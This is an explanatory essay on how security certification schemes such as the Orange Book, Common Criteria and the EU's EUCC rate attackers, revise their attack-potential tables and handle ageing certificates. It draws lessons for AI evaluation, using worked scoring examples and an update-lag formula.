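# How security certification schemes keep their threat models current, and what AI evaluation can learn from them

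## What does a security certificate assume about attackers, and how does that go out of date?

A security certificate is a formal statement that a product, system or organisation met a published standard when it was examined. Governments, banks and operators of industrial plant ask for certificates because they cannot test everything they buy. A certification scheme consists of the rules, laboratories and authorities that test against the standard and issue the certificate. Each scheme relies on a threat model, which is a set of stated assumptions about who attacks, with what skill, tools, time and access, and for what purpose. Rating a lock as burglar-resistant, for example, means assuming a burglar with a certain level of skill and certain tools. These assumptions go out of date because they describe attackers as they were when the standard was written, while real attackers keep getting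 better tools. People who evaluate AI systems for safety have run into the same problem, and they can draw on several decades of experience with security certification.

Three families of scheme are common in computer security, and they certify different kinds of things. Common Criteria, the international standard ISO/IEC 15408, is used to certify IT products such as smartcard chips, firewalls and printers. IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, is used to certify components, whole control systems and the process a manufacturer uses to develop them. Penetration testing, in which hired specialists attack a real system, usually ends in a report to the client, not a certificate. For this kind of testing, an accreditation body approves the testing firm, the individual tester or the procedure.

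### Who tests, who certifies and who relies on the result

Under Common Criteria, governments and industry experts write the standard. The vendor chooses a commercial laboratory and pays it to examine the product. A national authority licenses the laboratory, reads its report and issues the certificate that buyers rely on. That authority is typically the defensive arm of the country's signals intelligence agency, according to *Assurance and Sustainability* (Anderson, 2020).

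Letting vendors pick the laboratory is a weakness, because they will want one that asks few questions and finishes quickly. The authority's power to revoke a licence should keep laboratories honest, but Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, knew of no case in which an authority had used it. They also reported that the stricter laboratories complained of losing business.

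People who rely on a certificate may know very little about what is in it. For *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995), reporters at GCN, a trade paper for government computing staff, asked the chief information officer of a US defence agency about a reported weakness in Windows NT, which she had approved for use. She answered that her agency looked to the National Security Agency (NSA) for authority on such matters, and that the NSA had just certified the system at a level called C2. This was a reasonable answer from a busy official, but it depended entirely on what C2 meant. Sometimes the person who bears the consequences didn't choose the product. Murdoch and colleagues describe banks that cite certification in disputes with customers over fraudulent payments, often without disclosing the certification report.

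### What a certificate covers, and what ages

An authority certifies one version of a product, in one configuration, against a given set of threats, on a given date. The C2 rating of Windows NT, listed in June 1995, shows how narrow that can be. The NSA's evaluators examined version 3.5 with a particular service pack. Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview* describes the rating as covering a standalone "node", with the networking functions still under evaluation. Hardly anyone bought a server operating system to run it without networking or a floppy disk drive, but according to The Register's *NT scales C2 security heights*, the rating required administrators to disable both.

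From the day of issue, four things begin to age, and they do so at different speeds.

The standard's text changes slowly because many parties have to agree on it. For comparison, Anderson says the European Union's product safety standards are revised every seven to ten years.

The list of attacks that laboratories try can change faster if experts can add to it without reopening the standard, but it can also go unchanged. Anderson gives the example of high-security locks. In 2000 a laboratory might have required a lock to resist picking for ten minutes but ignored bumping, in which a burglar strikes a specially cut key to make the pins jump. By 2010 better tools had made bumping a major threat.

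A certificate records a past examination and does not change after it is issued. The authority can only let it expire or withdraw it. Insurance laboratories in Germany have withdrawn approvals of locks and safes as attacks improved. Those in the United States seem reluctant to do so, and Anderson suggests this may be because they fear lawsuits.

A product in use keeps changing through patches and new settings, and it may outlive its certificate. Murdoch and colleagues note that certificates for shop PIN terminals expire, but by then the manufacturer has probably discontinued the model. Terminals already installed may keep working for years.

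### Update lag

The delay that results from all this deserves a measure. Update lag is the time from the first public demonstration of an attack method to the day when no valid certificate rests on an evaluation that ignored it. It is a sum of four parts:

update lag = recognition + drafting + transition + remaining certificate life

Recognition is the time experts take to accept that the method is practical and belongs in the tests. Drafting is the time it takes to write the method into the standard or the laboratories' instructions. During the transition, laboratories may still finish evaluations under the old instructions. After that, the certificates already issued have to expire, which can take a full certificate term if an authority signed one on the last day of the transition.

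Suppose a researcher demonstrates an attack in January 2020, experts take 6 months to accept it, the drafters need another 12 months, the transition lasts 12 more, and certificates are valid for five years. The last certificate that doesn't account for the attack would then expire 90 months after the demonstration (6 + 12 + 12 + 60), in July 2027.

With these numbers, two thirds of the delay comes from certificates that nobody reopens. If the drafters worked twice as fast, the delay would fall only to 84 months. If the authority instead made laboratories re-examine every affected product within a year of the transition's end, the delay would fall to 42 months. If certificates had no expiry date and nobody withdrew them, the delay would have no upper limit. Murdoch and colleagues trace the idea of reopening certificates to the Ware Report, written for the US Department of Defense in 1970,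 which called for periodic recertification "as indicated by operational circumstances". They thought it prudent to recertify when a new criminal capability is discovered.

A product can be exposed to an attack for longer than the update lag, because criminals may use the method before anyone demonstrates it in public, and the product may stay in service after its certificate has lapsed.

### Failures with other causes

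Sometimes attackers defeat a certified product because its threat model is old. Anderson mentions bank vaults certified to resist attack for ten minutes that a modern angle grinder opens in much less. The vault is as strong as before, and the laboratory may have tested it well, but attackers' tools have improved. Three other failures look similar from outside but need different remedies.

A laboratory may miss a flaw that the threat model already covers. The Common Criteria specification for British PIN terminals required them to resist the attachment of a PIN-tapping device. Murdoch and colleagues found that on one model, the Ingenico i3300, an attacker needed only a hole in the casing and a bent paper clip to reach a line that carried unencrypted PINs. Revising the threat model would not have helped, because it already included this threat. The fault was in the procedure. A licensed laboratory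 had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had checked the work or issued a certificate, although vendors advertised such devices as if one had.

A certified product can also fail in a part that the evaluators did not examine. The IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant card on which banks kept cryptographic keys, was certified at the highest level of FIPS 140, the US standard for such devices. The evaluators examined the hardware and core software, but not the banking software that controlled who could use the keys and how. Through that software, an attacker could make two short keys, work out each by brute force (two days' work in 2001), join them into one long key and export the card's other keys encrypted under it. A longer list of attacks would not have exposed this flaw unless the laboratory had also been told to examine the banking software.

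Finally, a certificate can go out of date because the product has changed, even if the threat model is still accurate. Anderson argues that Common Criteria cannot handle commercial products that receive monthly security patches, because re-evaluation is outside its scope. Customers must then choose between installing a patch, which leaves them with an uncertified version, and keeping a certified version with a known vulnerability.

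These cases can overlap, since a new attack method can also pass through a component that nobody examined. The useful question is what the laboratory was told to try, and on which parts, at the time of the test.

### The Orange Book

The first serious scheme of this kind was American, and it is documented from start to finish. Until the 1960s an organisation could protect a computer by locking the room. Then time-sharing let many people use one machine at once, which raised the worry that an ordinary user might read someone else's secrets. The problem was pressing for the US Air Force, whose Military Airlift Command wanted to process occasional classified missions on machines that uncleared staff also used. In August 1983 the Department of Defense published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, called the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. Its writers worked mostly at a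 new centre within the NSA and at MITRE, a government-funded research corporation. NSA teams tested the products and awarded the ratings, and defence agencies relied on them.

The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria assumed that the attacker was an insider with a legitimate account but too low a security clearance, who wanted to read classified data on the same machine. The attacker could also use malicious logic, a planted program that copies secrets to where a less-cleared user can read them. The ratings ran from D, for products that failed, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system gave each user an individual login, controlled access to files user by user and kept an audit trail. From B1 upwards, the system also labelled data by classification and enforced the labels regardless of what users wanted.

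Managers chose a rating by calculating a "risk index", which the DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985) defines as the gap between the lowest clearance among the users and the highest sensitivity of the data. If the users were cleared for Secret (3) and the data was Top Secret (5), the index was 2, which called for a B2 system wherever malicious logic could get in. With uncleared users (0), the index rose to 5, which the Center considered too high for the technology of the day. The same document names threat severity as a factor in risk but leaves it out of the index because the clearance gap "can be uniformly applied". Managers could raise the index for local reasons, but the formula had no term for the attacker's skill, so a general improvement in attack methods would not have changed any recommended rating.

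Skill did enter through the testing. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Department of Defense Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983) set minimum efforts for the teams that tried to break each product:

| Division | Testers | Attacks of their own design | Duration | Hands-on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 graduates | 5 | 1–3 months | 20 hours |
| B | 3, one with a master's degree | 15 | 2–4 months | 30 hours each |
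| A | 3, two with master's degrees | 25 | 3–6 months | 50 hours each |

These are minimums, and some teams surely did more. But a product could earn a C2 rating after withstanding only two computer science graduates with five ideas for attacks and half a working week of hands-on testing.

Computing then moved to personal computers and networks, where a dangerous attacker didn't need an account. The Department of Defense (1985) invited proposals for revising the 1985 edition and undertook to review them "biannually", but no further edition followed. Instead, the NSA's centre issued interpretations, including a "Red Book" for networks. The National Academies' *The Orange Book*, an appendix to a 1991 report, found that the criteria had little to offer on networked systems, and NIST's *Proceedings of an Invitational Workshop on Information Technology Assurance and Trustworthiness* (1994) traced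 existing government guidance to the computer architectures of the early 1980s. Windows NT shows how long a rating could take. Microsoft signed its agreement with the evaluators in early 1992 and got the standalone rating in mid-1995. NT 4.0 was rated in December 1999, and Microsoft's *Deploying Windows NT 4.0 in a C2 Evaluated Configuration* lists machines joined to a network domain among its evaluated configurations.

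The scheme died mainly for economic reasons, not because its threat model was old. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, attributes its end mostly to weak demand. The planners had expected vendors to start at C2 and climb to B2 and beyond, but by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had made it that far, and commercial customers had no use for classification labels. Even the military had trouble with them. In a Navy experiment with email at several levels of secrecy, a system built on the underlying security model proved almost unusable. Lipner reviewed the criteria in draft while working for a computer manufacturer, so this is partly a vendor's view, but others agree on the economics. Schneier (2001), in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*, blamed expensive testing and ratings that did not suit civilian buyers. Anderson describes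 evaluations that took two or three years, so products on the approved list were always obsolete.

Other countries had built schemes of their own, which forced vendors to go through evaluation twice, and in 1999 the governments involved adopted Common Criteria as the replacement. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a 2025 paper for Microsoft, Baker calls setting security standards and testing against them "at best a partial success". One piece of evidence for this view came in the late 1990s, as the Orange Book was being phased out. Independent researchers began to look for flaws in commercial software and publish them, and by Lipner's account the evaluated products held up no better than the rest. That finding does not show whether the cause was old threat models, careless testing or narrow scope. In 2014 the American arm of Common Criteria gave up broad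 evaluations of operating systems, the task for which the Orange Book had been written, because the security benefit did not justify the cost.

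## How does Common Criteria rate attackers, and who revises the ratings?

The Orange Book's formula for choosing a rating left out the attacker's skill. Its replacement, Common Criteria, accounts for skill through attack potential, a score for the effort an attack takes. An evaluator who finds a way to break a product scores the attack, and the product fails if the score is too low for the level the vendor has claimed. Laboratories follow a general manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), for most IT products. Smartcards and similar chips have their own points table, which a standing group of experts revises every few years.

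### Five factors and five levels

Five factors go into the general score. An attack earns points for:

- the time it takes (0 for a day or less, rising to 19 for more than six months)
- the attacker's expertise (up to 8, for experts in several fields)
- the inside knowledge it requires (up to 11)
- the access to the product it requires (up to 10)
- the equipment (up to 9)

The evaluator adds up the points. Adding them makes sense because attackers can trade one resource for another, for instance by hiring an expert or buying better hardware to save time.

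The manual gives a simple example. The weakest pass number that users of a system can choose has four different digits and no runs such as 7654, which leaves 5,026 possibilities. An attacker can try five every five minutes and needs about 42 hours on average to guess the right one. The attack takes no skill, inside knowledge or special equipment, and it scores one point.

The manual describes the point values as "not mathematically proven" and lets authorities adjust them for particular technologies. The points don't include an attacker's motivation, which is considered earlier, when the people who write a product's requirements judge how much its data is worth to an attacker and choose a level to match.

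The levels are part of AVA_VAN, the Common Criteria requirements for vulnerability analysis. Each level specifies the attacker the product must resist and how thoroughly the evaluator must look for flaws.

| Level | Attacker to resist | How the evaluator looks for flaws | Lowest passing score, general table | Lowest passing score, smartcards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | Survey of public sources | 10 | 16 |
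| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | Adds an unstructured analysis of the product | 10 | 16 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-basic | Focuses on parts that cause concern | 14 | 21 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | Works through all the design evidence by a set method | 20 | 25 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | The same, against a stronger attacker | 25 | 31 |

The word "basic" is a little misleading, because a basic attack can involve an expert. An attack by an expert (6 points) with two weeks (2), brief access to the product (1) and ordinary equipment (0) scores 9, so a product at any level must withstand it. To pass AVA_VAN.5, a product must also withstand an expert (6) with two months (7), sensitive design documents (7) and specialised equipment (4), a total of 24 points.

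The level also determines how well informed the evaluator has to be. At AVA_VAN.1 and 2, evaluators need to know what they could learn from security mailing lists and regular bulletins. The manual does not expect them to search conference proceedings and university theses, where new attack methods often appear first, until AVA_VAN.3. Because of these reading requirements, a laboratory can do its job properly at a lower level and still pass a product that an already published method would break.

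### Why smartcards have their own table

In practice, the highest level, AVA_VAN.5, is used almost entirely for smartcards. *CC for Smart Cards and Mobile Security* (Slegers, 2017) reports that smartcards made up 52% of all Common Criteria certificates since 1999 and 98% of those at AVA_VAN.5.

Their points table appears in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The table is part of EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on Common Criteria. Under EUCC, this is a "state-of-the-art document", which sets out evaluation methods and can be revised by the authorities without changing the standard. The points below come from the February 2025 draft of version 2.

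The smartcard table splits each attack into two phases. Identification is the work of finding the attack and demonstrating it for the first time. Exploitation is the work of repeating it on another copy of the product. The evaluator assumes that a different attacker repeats it, using a step-by-step script from the first. Organisations that rely on certificates need to know how difficult each phase is, because a bank has a much bigger problem when somebody has put the script on the internet than when a laboratory can open a card after months of work. ENISA calls free sharing of the script a worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves.

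| Factor | Points for finding / repeating the attack |
|---|---|
| Time | under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months (exceptional) 6/10 |
| Expertise | layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; known to a few individuals 9/not practical |
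| Samples of the product | under 10: 0/0; under 30: 1/2; under 100: 2/4; over 100: 3/6 |
| Equipment | none 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke 7/8 |
| Open samples | not needed or public 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (finding only) |

The equipment classes depend mainly on purchase price. Equipment that costs up to €10,000 is standard, anything above €200,000 is bespoke, and the rest is specialised. Open samples are special versions of the chip on which the evaluator can run test programs without the usual countermeasures. Real attackers would have to steal them or persuade the maker to hand them over, so using them adds points to the attack's score. The evaluator scores the attack with and without open samples, and the lower total normally counts.

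The points from both phases are added to set the chip's rating. A chip with fewer than 16 points gets no rating. It resists attackers rated basic at 16 to 20 points, enhanced-basic at 21 to 24, moderate at 25 to 30, and high at 31 or more. If any factor is "not practical", the rating is high regardless of the total. This applies, for example, when extracting a card's keys takes a week but the bank cancels them within days of a reported loss.

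Time counts for more in the second phase. A few weeks' work scores 3 points for finding an attack and 6 for repeating it. This makes sense because a thief's profit depends on the effort per card. But adding the two phases' points together can hide an attack that is easy to repeat. A chip passes with an attack that scores 22 points for finding and 9 for repeating, and that 9 can mean that a proficient technician with specialised equipment needs less than a day per card.

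### Scoring one attack

In a hypothetical attack, someone tries to extract the secret key from a payment chip that encrypts data with AES, a standard cipher. The chip's electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the data it is processing. The attacker holds a probe over the chip, records the emissions during millions of encryptions and uses statistics to work out the key. This is a side-channel attack, which exploits physical leakage rather than a flaw in the cipher. The chip's designers have tried to prevent it by masking, which mixes the data with random numbers.

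| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Seven weeks | 5 | Ten days per chip | 6 |
| Expertise | An expert adapts a published method to the masking | 5 | A proficient technician follows the script | 2 |
| Knowledge | Details of the masking that the maker keeps to a small team | 6 | Nothing beyond the script | 0 |
| Samples | 15 chips, most of them ruined while opening the package | 1 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
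| Equipment | Probe station and fast oscilloscope (specialised) | 3 | The same | 4 |
| Open samples | None | 0 | – | – |
| Sum | | 20 | | 12 |

The total is 32, one point more than AVA_VAN.5 requires. This invented example is based on one by Thiebeauld (2015), in which an attack on an AES key scored only 26. That attack took less than a month to find and less than a day to repeat, and it needed fewer than ten chips. The masking in the invented example therefore adds 6 points: 2 for the longer search, 3 for the slower repetition and 1 for the ruined chips.

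A score of 32 does not yet mean that the chip passes. Attackers will choose the cheapest method that works, so the chip is only as strong as its lowest-scoring attack:

chip's score = the minimum, over all working attacks, of (finding + repeating)

A single attack that scores 29 makes the chip fail AVA_VAN.5, even if the laboratory's ten other attacks all score 35. The maker doesn't have to prevent attacks that score 31 or more. The laboratory records them as residual vulnerabilities, and the authority can issue the certificate. A chip can therefore be certified at the highest level even if the laboratory has broken it. In this example, the laboratory broke the chip in seven weeks and judged the effort to be beyond the attackers that the level covers.

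The minimum covers only the attacks that the laboratory knew about or thought of. It can fall when somebody invents a new method or when an old one gets easier. Suppose a company starts selling a measuring bench that deals with this kind of masking automatically. A proficient person could then do the expert's work (3 points less) in under a month (2 points less). The same attack on the same chip would score 27, which is enough for AVA_VAN.4 but not for AVA_VAN.5.

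One rule takes part of this decline into account. While a method is new, evaluators give points for the time and expertise that went into inventing it. Once the certification bodies declare it mature, evaluators give points only for the work of applying it to the product they are evaluating.

Small judgements can decide the outcome. Rating the person who repeats an attack as expert rather than proficient changes the score by 2 points, and the margin in the example is 1. According to ENISA, the developer, the laboratory and the certification body discuss the final score, and the certification body decides if they disagree. The developer, who pays the laboratory, may contest every number.

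Testing is much more thorough than under the Orange Book. ENISA suggests about three person-months for a new chip. A patient attacker can spend much longer, so evaluators may extrapolate, for example by recovering part of a key and estimating how long the whole key would take.

### JHAS and its revisions

The JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup (JHAS) produced the smartcard table. JIL stands for Joint Interpretation Library, a body of guidance shared by European certification authorities. According to Merle's *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, JHAS grew out of an informal group of chip and card makers, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers. The industry association Eurosmart now runs it. Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* calls the group "industry-led" and names an employee of the chip manufacturer STMicroelectronics as its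 director.

JHAS collects attacks and agrees on how to rate them. According to an abstract for CARDIS's 2012 *Workshop on Physical Attacks*, the experts did this because they worried about whether evaluations dealt with attacks close to the state of the art. Over the years they added more and more detail on the attacks that a laboratory must consider.

The public document contains the points table and outlines nine groups of attacks, including physical probing, fault injection (disturbing the chip so that it makes an error the attacker can exploit), side channels and attacks on the random number generator. Detailed descriptions and reference ratings are confidential and available only from the certification bodies. For each product, a laboratory must consider at least the attacks in the catalogue, agree with the certification body on which ones to carry out, and look for new ones itself.

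Common Criteria's public document *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013) lists seven versions between July 2002 and May 2013, roughly one every two years, and credits the security agencies of France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. The May 2013 version reorganised the material on side channels and added a chapter on keeping a card's applications apart.

By June 2020, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) included an annex on the effort of removing a chip's package. This effort can add as many as 6 points when the maker counts the package as part of the product.

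The February 2024 version of the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* differs from the 2013 version in two ways that matter for keeping up with attackers. First, an expert used to be somebody familiar with certain techniques, but is now somebody who can implement a newly published attack or devise a new one, while a proficient attacker follows existing procedures. Second, in 2013 each certification body decided alone when a method was mature, and the document assumed that they would agree, but by 2024 JHAS harmonised the date.

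The equipment ratings show most clearly how assumptions about the attacker have changed. In 2013 every scanning electron microscope and every focused ion beam (a tool for cutting and rewiring circuits inside a chip) counted as bespoke, which is worth 11 points over the two phases. In the February 2025 draft the low-end models count as specialised, which is worth 7. Networks of PCs linked over the internet have also moved from bespoke to specialised. Renting equipment made no difference to the score in the older version, but the newer one allows evaluators to reconsider the bespoke rating if an attacker could rent the machine. An attack with a low-end ion beam that scored 33 in 2013 would score 29 under the draft, low enough to fail a chip at the highest level.

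Other revisions have made it easier for chips to pass. An attack that needs the most closely guarded open samples now scores 9 points for them, up from 6. The new step for attacks that take more than four months can add 3 points in total, and the package can add more. These changes may well be right, because such samples are hard to steal. But the group that made them includes the companies whose chips are rated with the table, and the published version histories describe each change in one line at most.

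Adoption into European law takes more time. The European draft of February 2025 takes over the Joint Interpretation Library's text of February 2024. Its history lists only two changes: clearer rules on access to the most secret design information, and a reference to a new document on evaluating software together with an already certified chip. National authorities endorsed the draft in March 2025, but it then had to wait for the European Commission to amend a regulation. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), the agency's catalogue entry, gives 16 December 2025 as the date of the final version that now applies, which is 22 months after the Joint Interpretation Library's text. The wait does not seem to have delayed the addition of any new attack this time. The certification bodies can presumably update their confidential descriptions without the Commission, but a change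 in the points would have to go through the whole process.

### Products other than chips

Chips are unusual in having a permanent group that watches attackers. ENISA maintains a similar rating document, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), for products such as smart meters and the tachographs in lorries. For firewalls, operating systems and most other software, the threat model is mainly set out in a Protection Profile, a reusable set of threats and security requirements for one type of product.

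International technical communities of vendors, laboratories and authorities write and revise many of these profiles. Between versions, the American scheme publishes Technical Decisions, which correct or clarify individual requirements. New versions come slowly. The network device profile went from version 2.2 in March 2020 to version 3.0 in December 2023.

The main profile for security chips is even older. It dates from 2014, and its predecessor from 2007. Its age does less harm because it only lists the threats and requires AVA_VAN.5. The meaning of AVA_VAN.5 in a given year depends on the JHAS table and the attack list, so evaluators can still test a chip against recent attacks under the 2014 profile. The network device profile requires AVA_VAN.1, for which no group like JHAS supplies new methods.

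At these lower levels much of the analysis is a search for flaws that somebody has already reported. The Swedish certification body describes the procedure in CSEC's *Scheme Note 22* (2020). Evaluators should:

1. search vulnerability databases for every identifiable component, including third-party ones
2. report their search terms and their reasons for dismissing results
3. draw up a shortlist
4. check each item on it by analysis or testing

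If more than 30 days pass before the final report, they should search again.

This is more current than anything in the smartcard scheme in one respect, since a flaw reported last month will turn up. But the database lists flaws in particular products, so a new way of attacking a whole class of products may not appear there until somebody has used it on a component that the evaluator looks up. Buyers may not hear about stronger attacks either, because at AVA_VAN.2 CSEC asks evaluators to report leftover flaws only if an enhanced-basic attacker could use them, and to ignore any that require a stronger attacker.

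GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and the protected areas of phone processors, is trying to build a counterpart to JHAS that also covers software. Its chair, O'Donoghue (2026), describes the group in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*. Any GlobalPlatform member can join and send up to two experts, who must sign a confidentiality agreement. The group plans to produce a catalogue of software and hardware attacks, a new way of rating them, and a procedure for examining large amounts of code in limited time. Its documents are intended only as guidance, so that laboratories keep their independence.

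The smartcard table fits software badly, for several reasons that O'Donoghue gives. Smartcards often share a secret key, so extracting one key can endanger a whole class of cards. Connected devices usually have individual keys, and the danger is an attack repeatable remotely on millions of them. Makers also patch connected devices regularly. Finally, counting samples makes no sense for a remote attack.

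Suppose an expert (5 points) spends two months (5) finding a way into a phone, using an ordinary computer (1) and public information (0). Finding the attack scores 11. Anyone can then run it as a script within minutes on an ordinary computer, which adds 2. The total of 13 is below the lowest band, so nearly any software with one such flaw would get no rating, however much skill the attack took. Evaluators could not use the table to tell strong software from weak.

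O'Donoghue also argues that the smartcard method does not really consider attacks in several parts. In his example, an attack on the protected area of Qualcomm phone processors combined four vulnerabilities, and he rates finding each one at 6 to 8 points. His slides also list agentic AI as a new topic under "time".

### The 2022 and 2026 editions

The standard's view of attackers has changed little. The November 2022 edition was the first major revision since 2017 (Common Criteria, 2022, foreword), and it left the general points table and the five AVA_VAN levels as they were. The more important change was a new distinction between attack-based and specification-based evaluation (ISO/IEC, 2022). In attack-based evaluation, evaluators look for ways to break the product up to a given attack potential. In specification-based evaluation, they carry out tests that a Protection Profile's writers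 have set in advance, which makes results more comparable but ties the evaluation more closely to what those writers knew.

A further edition followed in May 2026. In the foreword to the part that contains the AVA_VAN levels, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) lists two main changes: revised terminology and the addition of a missing requirement for developers. All five levels remain. The companion volume on evaluation method, published the same month under the same general title (ISO/IEC, 2026), reports a review of the evaluators' individual tasks and marks the annex on vulnerability assessment as binding. Neither foreword mentions stronger attackers. If Common Criteria keeps up with attackers at all, it does so through the documents used alongside the standard.

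### The secret list

The most detailed of those documents is confidential, and there is a good case for keeping it so. A full description of how to extract keys from a chip would help criminals, and issuers often can't update cards already in use. ENISA puts the normal life of a card generation at three to five years, so a leaked method would stay useful for a long time. Confidentiality also makes it easier for competitors to cooperate. Thomas Schröder, who presented rating examples for JHAS, explained that the group had based them on theoretical designs, partly to protect the hardware developers.

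The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the list. A researcher who publishes a new attack cannot find out whether the list already contained it, when JHAS added it or how the members rated it. For chips, only insiders can therefore measure recognition, the first part of update lag. When somebody breaks a certified chip, outsiders also struggle to tell whether the list lacked the attack or the laboratory missed it.

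The standards bodies chose openness for ordinary software. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2012), a guide to vulnerability analysis under Common Criteria, relies on two public catalogues of common weaknesses and common attack patterns. Being equally open about chips would be risky, but JHAS could publish the name of each attack method and the date it declared the method mature, while keeping the instructions secret. Attackers would learn little that they can't already find in conference papers, and outsiders could finally see how long recognition takes.

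## What happens to a Common Criteria certificate when attackers improve?

When JHAS accepts a new attack on smartcards, laboratories start using it in new evaluations, but older certificates stay in force until they expire or a certification body withdraws them. A laboratory can also update an older certificate by re-examining the product. The European rules for this process are the most detailed.

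### Five years under the EUCC

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (European Commission, 2024) sets out the rules of the EUCC and has applied since 27 February 2025. Under Article 12, the certification body decides how long each certificate is valid, but needs the national authority's agreement to go beyond five years. A certificate issued for the full five years can't expire before 2030, so there is little experience yet of how the scheme treats old certificates.

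In the meantime, most of the watching falls to the company that holds the certificate. Article 27 makes it responsible for following reports of vulnerabilities in its product and in the components the product depends on. When it learns of a possible vulnerability, it has to go through the following steps (Articles 33 to 36):

1. It records the vulnerability and analyses the impact. If other certified products are built on this one, as a passport application is built on a chip, it also warns the holders of those certificates.
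2. Where applicable, it calculates the attack potential and compares the score with the level on the certificate.
3. If the product probably no longer meets the terms of its certificate, it sends a report to the certification body or the national authority.
4. If an attacker at the certified level could exploit the vulnerability, the holder proposes a fix and the certification body reviews the certificate. If no fix is possible, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

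The hypothetical payment chip's score fell from 32 to 27, too low for AVA_VAN.5, when a new measuring bench came on sale. The laboratory had recorded the attack as a residual vulnerability, which Article 35 requires the holder to monitor. The holder should therefore notice the bench, recalculate the score and report the result. If it can't correct the masking in chips it has already sold, the certificate must be withdrawn.

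The holder's duty is less clear when an attack method was previously unknown. The holder must react to information about its own product, and a conference paper about a competitor's chip may not seem to qualify. Article 27 also requires holders to "monitor the assurance expressed in the EUCC certificate", but doesn't specify how.

The time allowed for analysing a vulnerability depends on how serious and how exploitable it is, with no fixed deadline. This is reasonable, because a weakness in silicon can take a long time to understand, but it makes this part of the update lag hard to predict. Article 28 gives the certificate holder at most 30 days to propose a remedy when a product breaks the rules in some other way, but it excludes vulnerabilities. A holder that neglects its duties altogether gets up to 30 days to correct this, and repeated neglect leads to withdrawal of the certificate (Article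 29).

The certification body can also suspend a certificate while the holder works on a remedy. A suspension lasts up to 42 days, and the national authority can extend it to a year in total. The holder must inform its customers and stop advertising the product as certified, although the certificate remains valid throughout (Article 30).

### Reassessing a product that hasn't changed

In a reassessment, a laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis of an unchanged product because the threats to it have changed. Annex IV of the regulation gives this job to the laboratory that did the original evaluation. The laboratory reuses any results that still apply and collects new evidence about the conditions in which the vendor develops the product. Using the same laboratory saves money, but the same people may again overlook something they missed the first time.

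The 2024 text did not specify which decision should follow from each reassessment result. In December 2025, the European Commission adopted an amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462*, that does. If the product passes, the certification body either confirms the certificate or replaces it with one that expires later. If the product fails, the certification body withdraws the certificate and may issue a new one with a different scope, for instance one that excludes a function attackers can now break.

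The regulation does not define "different scope". An earlier draft of the scheme allowed a new certificate at a lower AVA_VAN level, according to Eurosmart's *Managing the risk for chip-based documents*. Under that draft, the payment chip, with its 27 points, could have continued at AVA_VAN.4.

The amendment also changed the transition rules. New versions of the state-of-the-art documents, including the smartcard points table, now apply to evaluations and reassessments that begin on or after the date they take effect. Evaluations already under way can finish under the old versions, because the Commission wanted to avoid disrupting them. This rule is fair to vendors, but it lengthens the update lag. If a laboratory began work on 28 December 2025, the day before the new table took effect, and the certification body issued the certificate a year later, that certificate could remain valid under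 the old table until the end of 2031. A reassessment begun in the meantime would have to use the new table.

Three parties can prompt a reassessment. The certificate holder can request one when the certificate has less than nine months left, or at any time to reconfirm that the product resists current attacks. The certification body can open a review for "justified reasons". The national authority must check at least 4% of certificates every year, chosen by risk, and can require the certification body to reassess the products in that sample.

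Not much compels any of them to act. Annex IV states that a request "shall be submitted" where there is a need to assess new threats, but it doesn't specify who decides whether there is a need or who submits the request. No article requires a reassessment after a set number of years, or whenever JHAS adds an attack to its list. A holder has a good reason to request one shortly before expiry, when it wants an extension. Before that, it has little to gain and could lose its certificate. At the minimum sampling rate, authorities would look at no more than one certificate in five during a five-year term.

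### Certificate life in other schemes

More than thirty countries recognise each other's certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Until 2019, these certificates stayed valid unless somebody withdrew them. Since 1 June 2019 they have lasted five years by default, after which they move to an archive and no longer count as valid. The Common Criteria Development Board's *Certificate validity* (2021) explains the change.

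The board says a certificate is "technically valid" only at the time of issue, because nobody can predict how attack methods will develop. The five-year validity is "administrative", a compromise between the needs of certification bodies and business. Buyers have to judge for themselves whether a three-year-old certificate is still relevant to today's attackers.

In 2020, while the European scheme was still in preparation, Eurosmart predicted in *The new paradigm of security certification of chip-based identity documents* that, with regular surveillance, a valid certificate would come to mean that the product still met its requirements. Under the regulation that followed, certificates are withdrawn over known flaws that the holder can't fix. But because so few reassessments are compulsory, a valid European certificate doesn't show that anybody has tried recent attacks on the product.

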